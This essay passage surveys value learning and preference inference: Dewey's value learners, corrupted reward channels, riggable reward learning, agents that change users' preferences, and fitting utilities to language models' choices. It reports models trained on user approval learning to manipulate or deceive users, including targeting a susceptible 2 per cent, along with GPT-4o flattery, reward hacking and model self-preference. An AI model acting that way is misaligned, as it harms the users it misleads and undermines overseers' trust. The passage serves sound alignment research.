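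Designers usually can't write down the right utility function, so Dewey also described agents that learn it. As *value learners and wireheading*, an online discussion of his work, explains, such an agent has a probability distribution over utility functions and rules for updating it from its history. The value of an action is

sum over histories h of P(h | past, action) × [sum over U of P(U | h) × U(h)]

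Here P(U | h) is the probability the agent would give to utility function U after history h. Button presses can now serve as evidence about U. If, under the agent's rules, its own presses are not evidence of what people want, it gains nothing by pressing the button. The designers still have to supply those rules, which amount to a behavioural model.

Evidence can also be wrong by accident. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward differs from the true reward in some states. For example, sunlight in one corner of a kitchen might blind a cleaning robot's dirt sensor, so that the floor always looks clean from there. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the reward for being in the corner only when it is there. Nothing contradicts the faulty reading, so the robot may stay in the corner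 forever.

Decoupled feedback lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. A person in the hall could tell the robot that standing in the corner doesn't clean anything. If at most q states produce false reports, reports from 2q + 1 different states are enough to find the true reward by majority vote. With two faulty states, for instance, at least three of five reports will be correct. IRL has a similar advantage, because someone's behaviour in one place can show what she values elsewhere.

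A majority vote fails if the same fault affects most of the reports. All five could be wrong if they come from one person and the robot can persuade her that the corner is a good place to stand. The robot might also block or bribe its other sources. Decoupling therefore works better against broken sensors than against a learner that can influence every source.

Everitt and colleagues also considered having the agent optimise less hard. Suppose a robot can stand in 100 places, and the one with the blinded sensor has the highest observed reward. A robot that maximises observed reward will always choose that place. If it instead picks at random from the 20 places with the highest observed reward, it chooses the one with the blinded sensor only 5 per cent of the time, but it will usually miss the best of the others. This helps only if most of those 20 places have high true reward.

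### When the learner can change the person

A robot with no reason to seize a button may still have reason to change what people want. Suppose a drug makes people care only about getting more of it. A robot that judges its plans by people's later preferences could give them the drug and then satisfy them easily. Dewey's formula allows this if P(U | h) is based only on what people want at the end of the history.

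*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. Suppose an assistant has to book dinner for a woman who is equally likely to want Thai or Italian food. The Thai restaurant is excellent, so booking it is worth 10 if she wants Thai, while booking the Italian one is worth 3 if she wants Italian. The wrong restaurant is worth 0. She gives her real preference if the assistant asks a neutral question, but she always agrees if it asks "You'd like Thai, wouldn't you?"

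If the assistant takes whatever she says as her reward function, the leading question gives it a score of 10. The neutral question gives it only 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5, so it will ask the leading one. It would ask it even if the question annoyed her and took 1 point off the score whichever food she wanted. Booking the Thai restaurant without asking would avoid that loss, so the assistant's choice is worse under both possible reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues list such choices among the pitfalls, along with refusing to learn and "learning" facts that the agent already knows.

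A learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the reward function it expects to learn on average. The process in the example is riggable because the assistant has a 50% chance of learning that she wants Thai if it asks the neutral question, but a 100% chance if it asks the leading one.

Armstrong and colleagues' stronger condition is that learning should be uninfluenceable, meaning the agent learns about facts in its environment that its actions don't change. Here the fact is what she wanted before it asked. An assistant that understood that the question was leading would know her answer was uninformative. Booking Thai would then be worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so it would ask the neutral question and get 6.5.

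An unriggable learning process can still let the assistant influence her answer. Suppose each restaurant is equally likely to have the only free table tonight, and the assistant can show her a page that promotes whichever one has it. She then says she wants that restaurant. She still says Thai half the time on average, so the page doesn't rig the process. But the assistant has made her answer match the available table, which makes its task easier whether or not she wanted that restaurant.

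*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) had earlier proposed an "indifferent" agent, which has no incentive to steer what it learns because it is compensated when its goal changes. If it switches from booking Thai for 10 points to booking Italian for 3, it gets an extra 7, so its score is the same whichever answer she gives. However, this also gives the agent less incentive to find out the truth. Compensation can also fail in Carey's example of the route around the off switch.

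These solutions assume that what she wants is fixed. But preferences often change, and an assistant that people use every day is likely to affect how they change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the MDP so that the reward function can change over time in response to the AI system's actions. The same event may then be good by a person's preferences on Monday and bad by her preferences on Friday.

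Suppose an app can show a man long articles or short video clips for ten days. At first he values a day of articles at 5 and a day of clips at 1. After one day of clips his preferences change, and he values a day of clips at 9 and a day of articles at 2. If the app maximizes the sum of how much he values each day at the time, it will show him clips, because they score 1 + 9 × 9 = 82 and articles score 10 × 5 = 50. Ten days of clips are worth 10 by his original preferences and 90 by his new ones, while ten days of articles are worth 50 by his original preferences and 20 by his new ones.

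Judging everything by his original preferences would protect him from the clips. But if he came to love jazz through his friends, the app would have to keep playing the music he liked before. Another rule would require both his earlier and later selves to approve of any change. This would also rule out the clips, but it could stop the app from teaching him anything that might change his tastes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight such standards and finds that each can either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. A learner that could infer his preferences perfectly at every moment would still have to choose between these standards.

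### Training on users' approval

Experiments suggest that language models can learn to influence people without anyone intending it. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained models on feedback from simulated users, who rated conversations about therapy, bookings and personal decisions with a thumbs up or down. The models reliably learnt to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better feedback. In one experiment, where only 2 per cent of users were susceptible to manipulation, the model learnt to recognise and target them while treating everyone else normally. A test on typical users would probably have missed the problem.

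The researchers also tried adding ordinary safety training and using another language model to filter out bad responses. These measures helped in some settings, but in others they made the manipulation subtler. Since language models played the users, the experiments show that training on such feedback can produce manipulation, but they don't measure how often this happens with real people.

A related problem occurred in a real product in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

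Flattery can also change what people want to do. In experiments with about 1,600 people, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) had participants discuss personal conflicts with either a flattering model or a less flattering one. Those who used the flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

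A reward model trained on those ratings would give higher scores to the flattering answers. It could not distinguish answers that satisfied the participants' existing preferences from answers that changed them. The researchers could detect the change because they had a comparison group, which a developer lacks when collecting ratings only from people who have already talked to the flattering model.

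## Reading a language model's preferences from its choices

A language model can also be the observed agent. Developers want to know what a trained model prefers, including preferences that nobody intended. Language models are in some ways ideal subjects, because a researcher can ask one the same question a hundred times without it remembering its last answer, and can inspect the network while it chooses. But most of the questions are hypothetical, so the model usually doesn't get what it chooses.

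### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, 10 with the outcomes in each order. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only about 9,000, mostly pairs whose outcomes had similar scores based on the model's answers so far.

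Mazeika and colleagues then fitted Thurstone's model, with a separate noise level for each outcome, to the choices of 18 open and 5 proprietary language models, and tested it on pairs they had held back. For GPT-4o, the fitted scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 92.0 per cent of the held-back pairs, compared with 50.3 per cent when they fitted the same model to random answers.

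The choices of more capable models generally fitted a utility function better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, where the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Their choices between lotteries were also closer to expected utility, so the utility of a 50 per cent chance of $100 was nearer the midpoint between the utilities of $100 and nothing. This held even when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, such as those of an election result.

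Some of the preferences were disturbing. To compare them, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people from a given country:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

They then calculated how many people from one country had the same utility to a model as one person from another. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

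However, a large exchange rate need not mean a strong preference. Suppose the curves for two countries both have a = 0.2, and one is higher by 0.46. The number of people from the other country must then be about 10 times as large, exp(0.46/0.2), to make up the difference. But if the noise for each outcome has a standard deviation of 1, the model would pick the favoured country only 63 per cent of the time when the numbers are equal. With a = 2, the same gap gives an exchange rate of only 1.26. A model whose choices hardly depend on the number of lives can therefore have extreme exchange rates even if nationality has little effect on its choices.

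The fitted utilities also depend on what a model believes. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model that thinks cancer has already been cured may place little value on news of a cure.

### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues varied the language, punctuation, option labels and phrasing of their questions, and also put them after long stretches of unrelated software code. For both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, utilities stayed highly correlated across these variations. Changes to a question's meaning have had larger effects.

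The original question presents each outcome as an observation about the world. Receiving $30 doesn't rule out that ten people were also saved from a terminal illness, so a model might treat the two as separate pieces of news. When a critic reworded the question to remove this ambiguity, GPT-4o-mini chose saving lives over $30 more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and both models showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions. One of the original researchers replied that exchange rates also move much closer to 1 when models reason before answering, and agreed that the models have no single utility function.

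The original pattern also appears in models other than GPT-4o, though. The online post *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports a replication in which newer models also rated people from sub-Saharan Africa far above Western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims far above Christians.

Context affects ordinary purchases too. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model chose a premium product more than twice as often when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. Calling the purchase a special treat instead of a normal one raised the rate by 248 per cent, and paying with a gift card instead of a current account raised it by 36 per cent. People also respond to such cues. As with Erna and the last apple, a treat and a routine purchase may be different options, so choosing differently need not be inconsistent.

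Surveys of models' opinions have similar problems. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) found that answers to moral questions differed significantly between versions of the prompt, and recommended averaging over several versions, including some with the answer scale reversed. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested whether a model's apparent cultural values are stable across survey designs and whether its answers on a few issues predict its answers on others, and concluded that such surveys have significant limitations.

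### Order, indifference and refusal

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues therefore interpret "always A" as the model's way of expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders counts "always A" as a 50 per cent preference for each option, and they found that this made the utilities much better at predicting held-out choices.

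Another explanation is that the first option gets a bonus. Suppose GPT-4o values the car 0.3 more than $3,000, but being option A adds 0.5 to an option's score. It would then always answer "A" here, but would choose the same outcome in either order whenever the gap exceeded 0.5. Averaging would record indifference where there was a small preference. Averaging would improve the predictions under either explanation, because it removes a bias unrelated to the outcomes, so the improvement doesn't show that the model is indifferent.

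The effect of answer order varies between experiments. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on different mixtures of opinions and measured how far they agreed with statements. In most cases, reversing the order of the answers also reversed the direction in which the mixture shifted agreement. The models seemed to have learnt to favour certain answer numbers. But in *AuAu* (2026), which tests models for authoritarian attitudes, reversing the answers changed the average score by only about 0.03. Researchers therefore have to check for order effects in each new test.

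Forced choices also hide refusals, because a model that would rather do neither of two tasks still has to pick one, and the learner records a preference for that task. The online post *do llms have stable preferences* avoids this by including "Do nothing" among the options. It fits a Bradley-Terry model to choices between tasks and sets the score for opting out at 0. If a task scores −1.1, the language model would opt out about three times in four.

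Models are also inconsistent when asked for amounts instead of choices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied models' estimates of what a person would pay for things. If a model estimates that someone would pay $50 for one lamp and $30 for another, it should also estimate that she would pay $20 to exchange the second for the first. Ford and colleagues found that models' answers were too inconsistent for any single utility function to summarise them faithfully. The models were estimating somebody else's preferences, so the study doesn't directly test the models' own.

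### From choosing to acting

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The two ways of asking therefore agree to some extent, but the model still doesn't have to do anything to save the painting.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. Each prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The outcome ranked high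 in that model's preferences in some prompts and low in others. Three language models judged the texts without seeing the promised outcome.

Texts written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the decided comparisons, which is consistent with chance. Larger gaps in utility made no difference, and the models wrote no better even to save 1,000 people than when the prompt mentioned no outcome. They could have written better, since texts written under a direct instruction to make an effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons with texts from the normal prompt. Texts from prompts that called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2 per cent.

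When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, the models' texts won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with texts written for no stated outcome, so the models didn't ignore the promises altogether. But they may have reacted to the harmful wording without believing that their work had consequences. If they didn't believe in the sponsor, the promised outcome could matter to them without affecting their work.

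Zhou and Ackerman conclude that misaligned preferences found in this way are not necessarily a safety concern. That seems right if the worry is that a model will work harder for outcomes it prefers, but a model can do harm without trying harder. A model that recommends which charity to support or which patient to treat first makes much the same kind of choice as in the original experiment. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied such cases at the UK AI Security Institute in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, models' preferences were reflected in their donation advice and in what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

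*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated the weight language models give to a partner's payoff and to the environment, first from one-off decisions and then from strategic games. Both weights were higher in the one-off decisions. A player's choice in a game also depends on what it expects its partner to do, so some of the difference could come from how the inference method models those expectations.

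One way to reduce this problem is to ask the model for its beliefs too. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues elicit a model's probabilities along with its decisions, then infer the weights on each kind of error that best explain the decisions. Suppose a model recommends treatment whenever it puts the chance of disease above 10 per cent. At the threshold, 0.1 × (weight on missing the disease) = 0.9 × (weight on unnecessary treatment), so the model treats missing the disease as nine times as bad as treating unnecessarily. The inference works only if the model bases its decision on the probability it states.

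### Recovering the reward from training

IRL can also start from a model's ordinary responses. In RLHF, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales. *IR³* (2026) reverses this calculation to look for reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores in ways its developers didn't intend. The learner sees one response from the trained model mixed with K responses from the starting model, and has to pick out the trained model's. If R is the inferred reward, it picks response i with probability

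exp(R(i)) / (sum of exp(R(j)) over all K + 1 responses)

The probabilities under the starting model cancel, so the learner doesn't need to know them.

In the earlier example, training raised the share of clear answers from 20 to 40 per cent. If the learner sees one answer from each model, one clear and one muddled, the clear one comes from the trained model with probability 0.73. The inferred reward is therefore 1 higher for clear answers, which is correct for β = 1. A learner that ignored the starting model would infer that the trained model prefers muddled answers, because 60 per cent of its answers are muddled.

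This method treats only the change made by training as evidence of a reward, and counts the starting model's existing tendencies as habit. As in other forms of IRL, several reward functions fit the same policy, which *IR³* acknowledges. For example, a gap of 0.25 with β = 0.25 would produce the same model.

*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) gives a way to check such methods. The researchers train a reward model to score how toxic a text is, use it to train a language model by RLHF, apply IRL to the result, and compare the inferred reward with the original. Developers rarely have such a clear standard to compare against. Even a perfect match would only show that IRL had recovered the reward used in training. The model may have learnt to produce high-scoring text without representing that reward anywhere.

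### Which thing has the preferences?

To use any of these methods, researchers must decide what the observed agent is. It could be the weights, which are the numbers set by training and shared by every copy of the model. It could also be the assistant character that the model normally plays, a single conversation, or a system in which several copies work together with tools.

Suppose a model books business trips. As the usual assistant, it chooses the train over the plane 80 times in 100. An airline also uses the model, with a prompt that tells it to play a salesman, and in that role it chooses the train 10 times in 100. Each role accounts for half of its use. In one conversation, the user has told the assistant that she hates flying, and if we repeat its next choice many times from that point, it takes the train 98 per cent of the time. Finally, a company combines the assistant with a second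 agent that rejects expensive tickets, which include most train tickets. Bradley-Terry scores give four different answers:

| What the learner treats as the agent | Share choosing the train | Score of train minus plane |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, across both roles | 45% | −0.20 |
| The assistant character | 80% | 1.39 |
| The conversation | 98% | 3.89 |
| The company's booking system | 5% | −2.94 |

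The first score suggests near-indifference, although neither character is indifferent. The score also depends on who uses the model. If the airline accounted for 90 per cent of use, it would fall to −1.59 without any change to the weights. The third score mostly reflects the user's preference, which the assistant is trying to satisfy. The fourth describes a system that nearly always chooses planes, although neither of its agents prefers planes as such. If the company raised its price limit, the system would choose trains more often.

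A language model's expressed preferences can change with its prompt. Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump, although the model's weights were the same. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites further evidence that assigned characters and examples in the prompt can substantially change a model's expressed preferences. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that telling a model which model it is can be enough to make it favour itself.

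One could instead say that the weights have a single preference, to play whatever part the prompt sets. This describes both the assistant and the salesman, but it predicts a choice only if we already know what each character would do. For most practical purposes, it is better to attribute preferences to the character, provided that they stay similar across conversations. Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences remained stable after long stretches of code, which suggests that unrelated context does not change them much. However, someone deciding whether to deploy the booking system needs to test the whole system.

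### Three readings of a good fit

A utility function that fits a model's choices well is, on the most modest reading, a useful summary of the model's behaviour. The test is how accurately it predicts answers to held-back questions of the same kind, compared with the accuracy random answers would give. The fits by Mazeika and colleagues and by Zhou and Ackerman pass this test, and most of the criticism does not undermine this reading. But the summary applies only to a particular question format. If rewording the question changes the exchange rates, each wording needs its own summary.

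Researchers can also use the fitted utilities to predict behaviour in new situations. To support this use, they have to state in advance what the utilities imply for some other behaviour, then observe that behaviour. They also need a control, such as instructing the model to make an effort, to show that the behaviour could have changed. So far, the utilities seem to predict advice better than effort. As with the medical AI earlier, good predictions in one setting don't guarantee good predictions in another. The type of choice also matters. When researchers had models choose actions with uncertain outcomes, the utilities they inferred described later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did.

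The strongest reading is that the model has internal goals that correspond to the utilities. Choices alone can't establish this, because a model could produce the same answers by imitating how a certain kind of character talks. Mazeika and colleagues therefore trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a network's internal activations, to predict the utility of each outcome. The probes did little better than chance in a small model, but in a model with 70 billion parameters they were nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities.

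A probe that predicts a model's choices may not be detecting its preferences. If the model likes maths problems, the probe could succeed just by detecting maths. The online post *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* proposes a way to tell the difference, using utilities fitted to choices among 10,000 tasks. If a change of context makes the model avoid maths, a probe that detects maths will still predict that the model likes maths tasks, while one that detects preference should change its prediction.

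A probe might find a preference that the network represents but doesn't act on. To test this, researchers can alter the activations that the probe reads and see whether the model's choices change. If its advice and effort changed too, that would be better evidence of a goal than a change in its answers to "A or B" questions alone. They could also repeat the test while prompting the model to play different characters. If the same activations tracked the assistant's preferences under one prompt and a salesman's under another, they would represent what the current character wants, and we would have little reason to attribute either preference to the weights.
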